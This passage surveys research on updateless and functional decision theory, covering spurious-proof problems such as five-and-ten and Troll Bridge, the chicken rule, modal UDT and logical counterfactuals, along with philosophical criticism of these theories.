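Alice has a low card. If she shows it, Bob says the probability that her card is high is 0, and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she would lose $1 whenever she had a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½ and she always loses 25 cents. Demski and Garrabrant point out that she would want to commit to secrecy before the deal. Once she has the low card, secrecy costs her 25 cents, though it would have saved her 75 cents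 if she had received the high card.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai proposed a decision rule under which the agent pays Omega. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that runs it. The agent works out how the larger program would run for each output it might give to its present input, and chooses the output with the best expected result. In counterfactual mugging, the larger program runs the agent if the coin lands heads and Omega's prediction of the agent if it lands tails, so the output "pay" affects both cases.

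This was the first form of updateless decision theory (UDT), the rule to do what one would have committed to before making the present observation. Demski and colleagues write the original version, UDT 1.0, as

π\*(o) = arg max(a) E[u | π\*(o) = a].

Here o is the observation, a is an action, u is utility and π\* is the agent's policy, which gives its action for every observation it could make. E is the expected value under the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before observing anything. An evidential decision theorist instead maximises E[u | o, a], which assumes that o has happened. The UDT formula assumes only that the agent would respond to o with a, which can be true even if o never happens. When o is heads, the formula gives 45 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the agent pays.

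UDT agents still learn from observations. In one of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn with five red and five white balls and, before each draw, has to state the probability that the ball will be red. After one red ball, UDT gives 4/9, the same answer as ordinary updating, because the answer it gives at that point affects its score only in cases where the first ball was red.

The philosopher William MacAskill missed this in one passage of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He objected that if someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found that she preferred hummus, she would have to keep choosing avocado if she judged her choice by her prior. Demski answered in the comments that the best policy by her prior is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer.

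UDT 1.0 has a different fault, which Dai noticed in 2010. Demski and colleagues illustrate it with a red button and a green button. An agent presses one, then the experimenter erases its memory of the choice and tells it that this is its second turn, and it presses again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. It knows these payments throughout.

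UDT 1.0 chooses the response to "second turn" while treating the response to "first turn" as something to predict. If it thinks the other press is red with probability r, pressing green is worth $10(1 − r) and pressing red is worth $5r, so red is better if r is above 2/3. An agent that expects itself to press red can therefore press red on both turns and get $5, when pressing green on both would have earned $10.

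Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = arg max(π) E[u | π\* = π].

The button game has four policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and UDT 1.1 selects green for both turns. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) explains that the agent finds its best policy before it receives any input and afterwards only has to look up its response. However, the number of policies grows very quickly. Two actions and 20 possible observations already give more than a million policies.

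Demski and colleagues think that a powerful agent could not realistically plan every response in one calculation, and would have to do some of its thinking as situations arose. They sketch proofs that agents following either version of UDT have no incentive to modify themselves, though the proof for UDT 1.0 needs stronger assumptions. Demski and Garrabrant say that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation, but an embedded agent like Emmy will sometimes think of possibilities that her earlier self did not.

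### Functional decision theory and logical dependence

Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's name for a closely related theory. An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. For evidential, causal and functional decision theory alike, Yudkowsky and Soares use the usual formula for expected utility but replace P(o | a) with P(a ↪ o; x), the probability of outcome o in the hypothetical case in which the agent observes x and does a. Evidential decision theorists construct this case by conditioning on the action, causal decision theorists by changing the physical action and its effects, and functional decision theorists by changing the output of the decision function and everything that depends on that output.

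To explain this dependence, Yudkowsky and Soares describe two calculators on opposite sides of the world that both show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. Neither result causes the other, but both depend on the same arithmetic, a relation they call subjunctive dependence. If both calculators were also pink, that would be a coincidence, and we could infer nothing about one from a change in the colour of the other. Newcomb's predictor has a model of the agent's decision function, so her prediction depends on that function, but a lesion has no such model. The functional decision theorist therefore takes only box B and also smokes. She pays the driver in Parfit's desert.

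Yudkowsky and Soares's theory assumes that the agent can tell which parts of the world depend on its decision function and how they would change if its output were different. This requires logical counterfactuals, for which they admit they have no satisfactory account. They call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory, but regard the problem as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false. In 2009, Dai had similarly assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplied the agent's beliefs about logical consequences. Researchers working on later versions of UDT tried to replace this subroutine with a search for proofs.

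The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a journal that rejected it. He published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), arguing that the comparison with mathematicians works against the theory. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the function recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million. Schwarz suggested that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes both boxes, which is an ordinary possibility.

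MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. It computes the same thing as ours if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, but something different if they use it as we do. He also points out that most predictors would not need a model of the agent. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking people where they came from. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, though the evidence that box B is full is of the same kind as before.

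Demski replied that a functional decision theorist could accept taking both boxes in that case, and that agents who can prove things about their own actions cause similar problems for evidential decision theory. He described FDT as an umbrella term deliberately left somewhat vague and UDT as the clearer example. A philosophical journal did publish a statement of FDT, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in 2020.

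### A digit of pi instead of a coin

The problem of logical dependence becomes harder to avoid if Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Suppose it uses the millionth digit of pi, which the agent has not calculated. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $10. If the digit is odd, Omega gives $100 to an agent that would have paid had it been even. An agent that considers both cases equally likely values the policy of paying at $45, as with the coin.

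Unlike the result of a coin flip, however, the digit could not have been different. If it is even, a logically omniscient prior assigns "even" a probability of 1. Under this prior, paying is worth −$10, so a UDT agent refuses. To pay, the agent has to judge its policy by what it believed before it knew the digit, so it needs probabilities for mathematics it has not yet worked out. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical updatelessness and listed it as a major open problem in 2019.

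One difficulty is deciding how much mathematics the agent should pretend not to know. With a coin, it can use its beliefs from before the toss. The digit was never undecided, so the agent can only use its beliefs from some earlier stage of its own reasoning, and its choice depends on which stage. If it uses a stage at which a quick but unreliable calculation had made it 95 per cent sure that the digit was even, paying has an expected value of 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × 100 = −$4.50, so it should refuse. Very early beliefs are not a safe standard either. One way to produce such beliefs is logical induction, in which a procedure called a logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it calculates for longer. Demski and colleagues observe that a logical inductor's first probabilities can be almost anything, which makes them a poor prior for UDT.

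The prediction is also harder to define. If the digit is really odd, Omega must determine what the agent would do if told that it is even. An agent with enough time could calculate the digit and discover that it had been told something false, whereas it could not calculate how a coin had landed.

Demski and colleagues want an agent to use the results of its thinking as the agent with the biased coin uses the practice tosses. It should act as if it had updated on those results, unless its choice affects what happens in the cases they rule out. They do not yet know how to achieve this. It is not even clear what counts as an observation when an agent changes its beliefs only by thinking for longer. They suggest using the agent's entire state of belief as the observation. Demski and Martín Soto had developed a version of UDT for such agents in 2023, but by their own account it was not very good.

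### Paying after the loss is certain

Many philosophers reject the updateless answer even for an ordinary coin. Under MacAskill's proposed principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that knows exactly what each action will bring should take the one with the best result. Someone who has seen the coin land heads knows that paying costs $10 and brings nothing, so under this principle they should refuse.

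MacAskill supports this principle with an example in which an agent chooses between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted that the agent would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. No one else is alive, and no one will ever predict the agent again. FDT recommends taking the left box, because an agent that did so would almost certainly have found it empty. MacAskill finds this less plausible than anything causal or evidential decision theory recommends.

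Judged in advance, the policy of going left carries a one in 10^24 chance of death, and the policy of going right costs $100. Going left is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10^26. Demski replies that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and that a policy should be judged by the probabilities in that account. In this case, agents who would go left almost never see a bomb. But MacAskill's agent is already looking at one, and Demski's standard of success does not give that agent a reason to care how well its policy would have done in other cases.

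Yudkowsky and Soares try to weaken such intuitions with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts a million dollars in box B if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. Most people would take both boxes, though many of them would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, which has the same structure. An evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold before entering the room, since seeing the million would lead her to take both boxes and the predictor would know this. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd that a rational agent would expect accurate information to harm her. They argue that if it is rational to commit in advance, it is also rational to act as if one had done so.

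Schwarz does not accept this last step. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on anyone's future behaviour. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz replies that this person already faces it and can no longer choose to avoid it. One LessWrong commenter argues that the person making the choice might be only a hypothetical version of the victim, whose refusal deters the blackmailer. This does not persuade Schwarz, who is sure that he is real. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

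Supporters of FDT usually appeal to results, and their opponents ask how to measure them. Among people who already face the blackmailer, those who pay do better, but those known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because fewer blackmailers approach them. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might gain from FDT in a world like ours, but he would rather build a causal decision theorist that cares about others and has enough pride to resist blackmail. Results also depend on the environment. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (2026) describes an imaginary government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reply to the post points out that someone could punish the followers of any theory in this way, and that supporters claim success for FDT only in "fair" problems, where outcomes depend on what agents do and not on how they decide. Schwarz and MacAskill had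 both objected that no one has defined fairness in a way that doesn't already favour FDT.

MacAskill suggests that causal decision theorists can evaluate acts and characters separately. For example, defecting may be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though the best character to have is a cooperative one. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) describes the debate as a deadlock between firmly held intuitions and proposes treating FDT and its relatives as theories of commitment. Under this proposal, a designer choosing an AI's policy before it meets Omega could agree that the AI should pay, without settling whether paying is rational for someone who has just seen the coin land heads.

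## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that proves it should take less

Proof-based versions of UDT replace Wei Dai's "mathematical intuition subroutine" with a search for proofs. For each action a, the agent tries to prove a sentence of the form "if I take a, I get u", then takes the action with the highest u. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev designed several such agents, building on ideas from Nesov, Dai and others. Fallenstein first pointed out that valid proofs could lead such an agent to a bad choice, and Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) gave a concrete case.

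The usual illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

### The agent and its universe

Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its universe as two short programs, A and U:

```
A():
    spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
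        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5
```

A outputs the bill the agent takes, and U outputs the amount of money the agent ends up with. Quining lets each program refer to the other's text.

The agent takes the $10 by default and switches to the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 is worth more. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though U pays the value of whichever bill the agent takes.

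To see why, let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The first half is plainly true. The following argument shows that PA proves both halves, even though the second looks false.

1. Suppose that P is provable, which is □P.
2. The agent's long search then comes across a proof of P.
3. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y and the agent returns 5. (If it found some other proof with x > y earlier, it also returns 5.)
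4. Since A() = 5, the universe returns 5. This makes the first half of P true.
5. Since A() = 5, the statement "A() = 10" is false. In standard logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then", so the second half of P is true as well.
6. Therefore P is true. Steps 1 to 5 use only the text of the two programs, so PA can carry them out, and it proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
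8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Step 2 does not account for the limit on the agent's proof search. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length fixes this if the limit is large enough.

Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious. Its conclusion that taking the $10 bill leads to $0 is true, but only because the agent does not take it.

### Why more thought does not help

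The statement that PA proves, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", is true. It rules out only the case where A() = 10 and U() is something other than 0, and this agent takes the $5. The agent resembles Compliant, the program that presses a button because it can prove that it will. The agent makes P true by acting on the proof of P.

A longer search would not find an error, because there is none. PA also proves the natural sentence "if A() = 10 then U() = 10". The two sentences together correctly imply that A() is not 10, but nothing in the logic indicates that the agent should use the natural one for its decision. Experience doesn't help either, since the agent would have to take the $10 to see what it got. Demski and Garrabrant expect a similar problem in agents that don't use proofs. An agent that wrongly believes an action is bad avoids it and may never collect the evidence that would correct the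 belief.

Demski and Garrabrant do not expect future AI systems to leave $10 bills on the table. A person who is sure of taking the $10 may also have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but these do no harm because the $5 really is worse. The formal agent has its absurd belief about the better option. They take this as a sign that people consider alternatives in a way nobody has yet managed to formalize, even for a case in which the agent knows everything and only has to pick the larger sum.

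Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the fault to the comparison between actions. An agent that takes any action it can prove is worth at least $7 would need a proof of "if A() = 5 then U() is at least 7" to take the $5. But taking the $5 would make the condition true and the conclusion false, so PA would have proved a falsehood. This agent relies only on what it has proved about the action it takes, so it cannot be misled by a statement that is true only because its condition is false.

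An agent that looks for the best action also relies on claims about the actions it rejects. Finding the best action is usually unrealistic, but Fallenstein shows that the problem can remain for a more practical agent called a "meliorizer". A meliorizer has a fallback action and departs from it only if it can prove that another action is better. Demski and Garrabrant's agent is a meliorizer with the $10 as its fallback.

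### Searching for short proofs first

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because in their program a proof can only lead the agent to take the $5. A fairer design would look for any proofs about what the two actions lead to and take whichever action they show to be worth more. Its choice would depend on the order in which it searched for proofs. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the text of U gives a very short proof that each bill is worth its face value.

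This works only while the universe is easy to predict. Slepnev inserts a long, complicated calculation into the part of the universe program that pays $10. The calculation doesn't change the payment, but a natural proof now has to include all of its steps. The spurious proof doesn't, because it needs only the part that pays $5 and some facts about the agent's own search. If the natural proof takes a million lines and the spurious one a thousand, the agent finds the spurious one first and takes the $5. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ended in a payment of $0, the agent might choose correctly for a spurious reason.

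One reader suggested rejecting an implication whenever "I don't take this action" has a shorter proof than the implication. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer. Any guarantee would then depend on the exact order in which the agent lists its proofs.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out how the order in which payoffs are tested matters for a simple class of agents. For each action, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove, using a halting oracle to find out whether a proof exists. If PA proves that the agent will not take an action, every payoff is provable for that action, so the agent records whichever it tests first. Otherwise it records the true payoff.

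Suppose the agent tests 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill. If PA proved that the agent does not take the $10, the agent would record 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10, and would take the $5. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if it is provable that A() is not 10, then A() is not 10". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that A() is not 10, and the agent takes the $5. If the agent had tested 10 first for the $10 bill, the argument would have failed and the agent would have taken the $10.

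### Uncertainty and random exploration

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the five-and-ten problem often remains even when an agent is slightly uncertain of its own behaviour. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that it faces the problem, the spurious argument can still go through within that 95 per cent. They are answering the common objection that no real agent can be certain of its own behaviour, because even with perfect knowledge of its program it can't be sure of its hardware.

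Uncertainty gives every action a defined expected utility, but the value can be absurd. In Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example, the agent avoids the best action because it believes it would take that action only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. This belief is accurate, but only because the agent acts on it. Making cosmic rays rarer doesn't help, because the expected utility is conditional on the agent taking the action, however rarely that happens.

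Another remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε. If ε is 1 per cent and the agent meets the five-and-ten problem a thousand times, it chooses at random about ten times and takes the $10 about five of those times. It can then learn from experience that the $10 bill is worth $10.

This works only if the agent cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent explore with a rule that if it is too sure which action it will take, it takes a different one.

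Even then, exploration shows only what happens when the agent takes an action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an epsilon-explorer applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who would never steal, and is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's source code. Stealing as a random exploratory action may be profitable, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or sees no point in punishing a single anomaly. But an agent that learned from this to steal routinely would not get the job.

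The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees the agent's usual choice but not its random ones. An agent that usually takes only box B gets $1,000,000, and $1,001,000 when it occasionally takes both boxes, so it learns to take both. The predictor then leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. When it occasionally takes box B alone it gets nothing, so it keeps taking both.

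### The chicken rule

In 2011 Nesov found a way to stop the agent from proving that it will not take an action. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) uses it in an agent with three steps:

1. If PA proves "A() is not a" for some action a, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "if A() = a then U() = u".
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

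Slepnev and Nesov call the first step "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

In the five-and-ten problem, PA can prove the two natural implications from the text of U, that taking the $5 bill leads to $5 and taking the $10 bill leads to $10. Suppose PA also proved the spurious "if A() = 10 then U() = 0". U() cannot be both 0 and 10, so PA would also prove that A() is not 10. Step 1 would then make the agent take the $10, or some other action that PA had ruled out. Either way, PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it doesn't prove the spurious implication. The agent passes step 1 without acting, finds only the natural implications and takes the $10.

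The agent also takes only box B in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs the agent's program. The agent's proofs cover every place where the universe uses its output, so the condition "if A() takes only box B" applies to the prediction as well as the choice. Slepnev says the proof transfers easily to the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs.

The agent needs the halting oracle because step 1 has to establish that no proof exists, and there are infinitely many proofs to check. Earlier versions searched only proofs up to a fixed length, but Slepnev disliked including a number unrelated to the problem. With the oracle, he could define optimal behaviour in a deterministic world as taking whichever action the agent's formal system proves to be best, if there is one. The system cannot itself prove that spurious implications are absent, because the argument for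 their absence assumes that the system is sound.

Benson-Tilsen found the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It was also unclear whether an agent that could edit its program would keep the rule. The rule is hard to extend to probabilities, too. An agent could immediately take any action it assigned probability 0, but in one framework for probabilities over logical theories, this might give the action only an infinitesimal probability.

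Benson-Tilsen nevertheless showed that something like the rule is unavoidable for the agents that test payoffs in a fixed order. If the designer knows only the possible actions and payoffs, the only search order that guarantees the best result tests the highest possible payoff first for every action. This has a similar effect to playing chicken, because if PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record the highest possible payoff for that action, which would make it attractive.

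### Looking for the best outcome first

Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014) builds a new design around this idea. The design uses provability logic, the modal logic of the symbol □, so Fallenstein and others call the agent modal UDT. As Fallenstein describes it, the agent starts with the best outcome and checks, for each action in turn, whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action for which PA proves this. If there is no such action, it moves on to the second-best outcome, and so on. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

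In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a way to get $10. It can prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", so it takes the $10. A spurious proof that taking the $10 leads to $0 would not deter it, because it considers $0 only after failing to find a way to get more. If PA is sound, the agent also never acts on a spurious proof that taking the $5 leads to $10, because it would then take the $5 and get only $5, and PA would have proved a falsehood.

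Harmless spurious proofs can remain. In the comments on Slepnev's post, Fallenstein described an agent that checks the $10 bill before the $5 bill. PA can prove that this agent takes the $10, so it can also prove, for any outcome, that taking the $5 leads to it. These proofs don't matter because the agent has already made the right choice. Fallenstein wrote that it is more accurate to say that, on the problems Slepnev had in mind, the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious implications.

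Fallenstein also proved that for every "fair" problem that provability logic can express, there is a true axiom that, when added to PA, lets modal UDT get the best available outcome. The axiom can state which action leads to which outcome. A problem is fair if PA can prove that the outcome depends only on the agent's action. Newcomb's problem can count as fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent does.

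Fallenstein's *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens the result by comparing modal UDT with any rival decision theory written in provability logic. Suppose the agent's proof system can prove that the rival takes a certain action and gets a certain outcome. Since the problem is provably fair, the system can also prove that the agent would get the same outcome by taking the same action. The agent's search will find this proof unless it has already stopped at an outcome at least as good, so the agent does at least as well as the rival. A comment on the post reports a simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff. The designer can use a strong enough consistency assumption instead of a special axiom for each problem and rival. The assumption is that PA is consistent, that PA remains consistent when this is added as an axiom, and so on for enough levels. Fallenstein checked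 that the result also holds for a version of the agent that plays chicken.

These theorems require true axioms and an agent that can determine when no proof exists. Before settling for less than $10, an agent with a halting oracle can be certain that it has no provable way to get $10. Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran also had a more complicated version for agents that search only for proofs of limited length.

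No single agent of this type does best on every fair problem. For any given version of modal UDT, one can construct a problem that gives the second-best outcome to any agent that takes the action this version would take, and the best outcome to every other agent. The problem is fair by Fallenstein's definition because it treats all agents that take the same action alike. A version with stronger axioms can succeed on this problem, but it fails on the one constructed for it. Modal UDT also fails on Troll Bridge, where the possibility that its own reasoning is unsound keeps it from crossing a safe bridge.

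### Fixing the agent's output by hand

One later proposal treats the universe as a program with a slot for an agent. To evaluate the $10 bill, the agent writes a modified copy of itself that always outputs 10, and proves what the universe pays when this copy is in the slot. It does the same with a copy that always outputs 5. The proofs are very simple and give $10 and $5. Neither result depends on which bill the real agent takes. The Löbian argument therefore cannot begin, because it needs the agent's rejection of the $10 to make a false claim about that bill true.

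The main objection is that this is essentially Pearl's method of intervening on an action, which would make the agent a causal decision theorist. It might therefore fail on the problems for which Slepnev and others designed proof-based UDT. Their agent receives the text of the whole universe and has to work out where its output matters, even if a copy of its program appears in a different form. An intervention changes only the slots that someone has marked, so an agent that relies on it would still defect against an unmarked copy of itself. Benson-Tilsen had considered a similar substitution in 2014 and agreed that it would give correct values for simple problems, but wanted to study agents that could recognise their own copies by deduction.

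The proposer answered that the aim was only to make very easy decisions work, and that a designer could probably build other decision theories, including UDT, on the same method. But the proposer also conceded that the method has trouble with programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if their cooperation is what makes the other player cooperate. Each modified copy always does the same thing, whatever the other player does, so such a program would defect against both copies, and the agent would conclude that it should defect too. To avoid this, the proposer had to assume that other agents treat a fixed commitment the same way as a decision made on the spot.

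Demski and Garrabrant had already argued that a problem written with a place to insert an agent leaves out the hardest part, which is dividing the world into the agent and everything else. The person who writes the problem has already made that division. An embedded agent cannot observe it from inside the world and has to decide without it.

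## The Troll Bridge problem and the search for logical counterfactuals

Modal UDT, which first looks for a provable way to get its best outcome, takes the $10 bill in the five-and-ten problem. The MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat found a different problem, in which a Löbian proof makes the same agent turn down a good option. Demski gave the problem its usual form in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

### A bridge that is safe for a consistent agent

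An agent wants to cross a river. It can use a bridge or take a worse route through the stream. A troll blows up the bridge, with the agent on it, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". For an agent that acts on proofs in PA, the dumb reason is that PA is inconsistent, which would let it prove anything. The payoffs are

cross, if PA is consistent: 10
cross, if PA is inconsistent: −10
stay off the bridge: 0

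Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so the agent should get 10 by crossing.

The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it checks whether it can prove that crossing leads to it, then whether it can prove that staying off does, and it takes the first action for which it has a proof. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

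1. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses.
2. PA easily proves that staying off pays 0, so the agent would settle for that before it considered −10. It can have crossed only because PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that crossing pays 0.
3. Both results conflict with B, since the agent cannot get two different payoffs. PA therefore proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", because the condition is false. This is the first proof the agent looks for, and it crosses if the proof exists. PA can verify that the proof exists, so PA proves that the agent crosses.
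5. PA has now proved that the agent crosses and that it does not. PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves B, then B is true. This argument uses only the programs of the agent and the troll, so PA can carry it out, and it proves □B → B.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

If PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof that crossing yields 10 or 0, because a contradiction would follow from such a proof by steps 3 to 5. It therefore does not cross, even though the bridge would have held.

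A designer could add the axiom "PA is consistent" to the agent's reasoning system. The agent could then prove that this bridge is safe, but it would refuse to cross if the troll tested the consistency of the stronger system instead.

### Whether refusing is a mistake

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, because the agent reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. He doesn't object to the refusal itself. The safety of the bridge depends on the consistency of PA, which the agent cannot prove, and an agent that acts only on proofs cannot take a calculated risk.

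The mistake is clearer in an agent that can weigh risks. This agent follows the chicken rule, which makes it take any action to which it assigns probability 0. If neither action has probability 0, it takes the one with the higher expected utility, and it stays off the bridge if the expected utilities are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

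Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, and it crosses anyway. It cannot have crossed to maximize expected utility, since staying off the bridge is worth 0, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Once again, if the agent can prove that crossing is bad, then crossing is bad, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that crossing is bad. An agent that thought an explosion had a 1 per cent chance would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8. This agent gives the explosion a probability of 1, so it would stay off the bridge even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point.

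One objection is that a real agent has seen only some of the proofs that exist, so it may expect crossing to go well even if PA proves otherwise. If "provable" means only what the agent's own search can find, the usual form of Löb's theorem no longer applies. Demski answers that the argument only requires the agent to accept the proofs it sees and eventually to see the Löbian one. He considers an agent that learns with a logical inductor and sometimes explores at random, facing a troll that also punishes exploratory crossings. Demski says, without giving a proof, that this agent may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, until it finds the Löbian argument and stops. A simple trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning can avoid this if it starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing, because it then crosses every time and has no reason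 to stop.

Some readers of Demski's post defended the refusal. According to one, the agent reasons that it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. It would then have proved that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so the bridge would blow up. Another pointed out that anyone who knew the agent's program and saw it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent, so the agent is right about what kind of agent it is. A third reader thought this inference suits an observer but not the agent, which should consider only what its crossing would cause.

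Demski compared the agent to a chess player who sees that she can sacrifice her queen and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the sacrifice would fail. After a long exchange, he conceded that a foolish-looking move can be evidence of later mistakes. The reasoning is circular only if the move looks foolish solely because of the mistakes it is supposed to predict. He thought the proof-based agent might have an independent reason to distrust crossing, because it never takes a risk it can't prove safe, whereas the probabilistic agent has no such reason.

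The disagreement is about whether the agent may treat the consistency of PA as depending on its action. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory told Demski that it may do so and that the problem is therefore unfair.

Troll Bridge also casts doubt on the chicken rule as a solution. The rule keeps agents from accepting the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common, but agents that follow it can accept the proof about the bridge. He suggests that avoiding both problems may require a full account of logical counterfactuals, which would explain what "if I crossed" means for an agent that does not cross.

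### Changing an algorithm's output

In most AI research, counterfactual reasoning is about physical causes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), on systems that learn to predict how an environment responds to actions, describes the usual three steps. If a delivery robot took the hill and skidded, one infers from the skid that there was ice, changes the action to taking the long road, and predicts what would have happened with the ice still there. In cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, however, this method changes the agent's choice but leaves the choices of its copies unchanged.

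Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, first tried to extend the causal method to logic by giving the agent's algorithm its own node in the graph and making every copy's action depend on it. To evaluate an action, one changes the algorithm's node and follows the effects. This correctly links the actions of two identical players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adding a second node for randomness lets the graph represent an opponent who copies the agent 80 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. But somebody has to draw the graph, and Soares and Fallenstein could not say in general which other algorithms a change should affect.

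They then replaced the graph with proofs, as modal UDT does. The programs of the agent and its environment refer to what PA can prove about them, and a theorem of provability logic guarantees that such circular definitions have exactly one solution, called a modal fixed point. "If I did X, I would get Y" means that PA proves that doing X implies getting Y. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the agent first looks for a proof that some action gets it 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. It finds none, because the copy always does the same as the agent. It then looks for a proof that some action gets it 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

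The method can fail when it evaluates the choices of a different program. Suppose a program can choose High, Medium or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and always chooses Low. PA proves that the program does not choose Medium, so PA also proves that if it chooses Medium, it gets 3. If the method tests Medium before High, it identifies Medium as the program's best option. This error disappears when the agent evaluates itself, because acting on that implication would make it false, and PA does not prove false statements. The method still gives the wrong answer in the Troll Bridge problem.

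### Short proofs and real consequences

Another idea uses the length of proofs, which is enough to separate natural proofs from spurious ones in the simplest five-and-ten problem. After a MIRI workshop, Garrabrant conjectured that if "P implies Q" has a short proof, and "P implies not-Q" has only much longer proofs or none, then Q is what would really happen if P were true. He left the conjecture informal because nobody had a definition of what would "really" happen to test it against.

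Eisenstat refuted it with an early, abstract form of Troll Bridge. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a simplified version:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent: return 10
        otherwise: return 0
    otherwise: return 5

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10": return 1
    otherwise: return 2
```

Action 1 is crossing the bridge. Since PA is consistent, one would expect the agent to get 10 if it crossed. But PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0". The argument for this starts by adding to PA the assumption that A() = 1 and U() is not 0, which gives a larger theory T.

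1. In T, PA must be consistent, because the agent would otherwise get 0.
2. In T, the agent took action 1, so its search succeeded and PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA also proves that A() = 1, and therefore that U() = 10.
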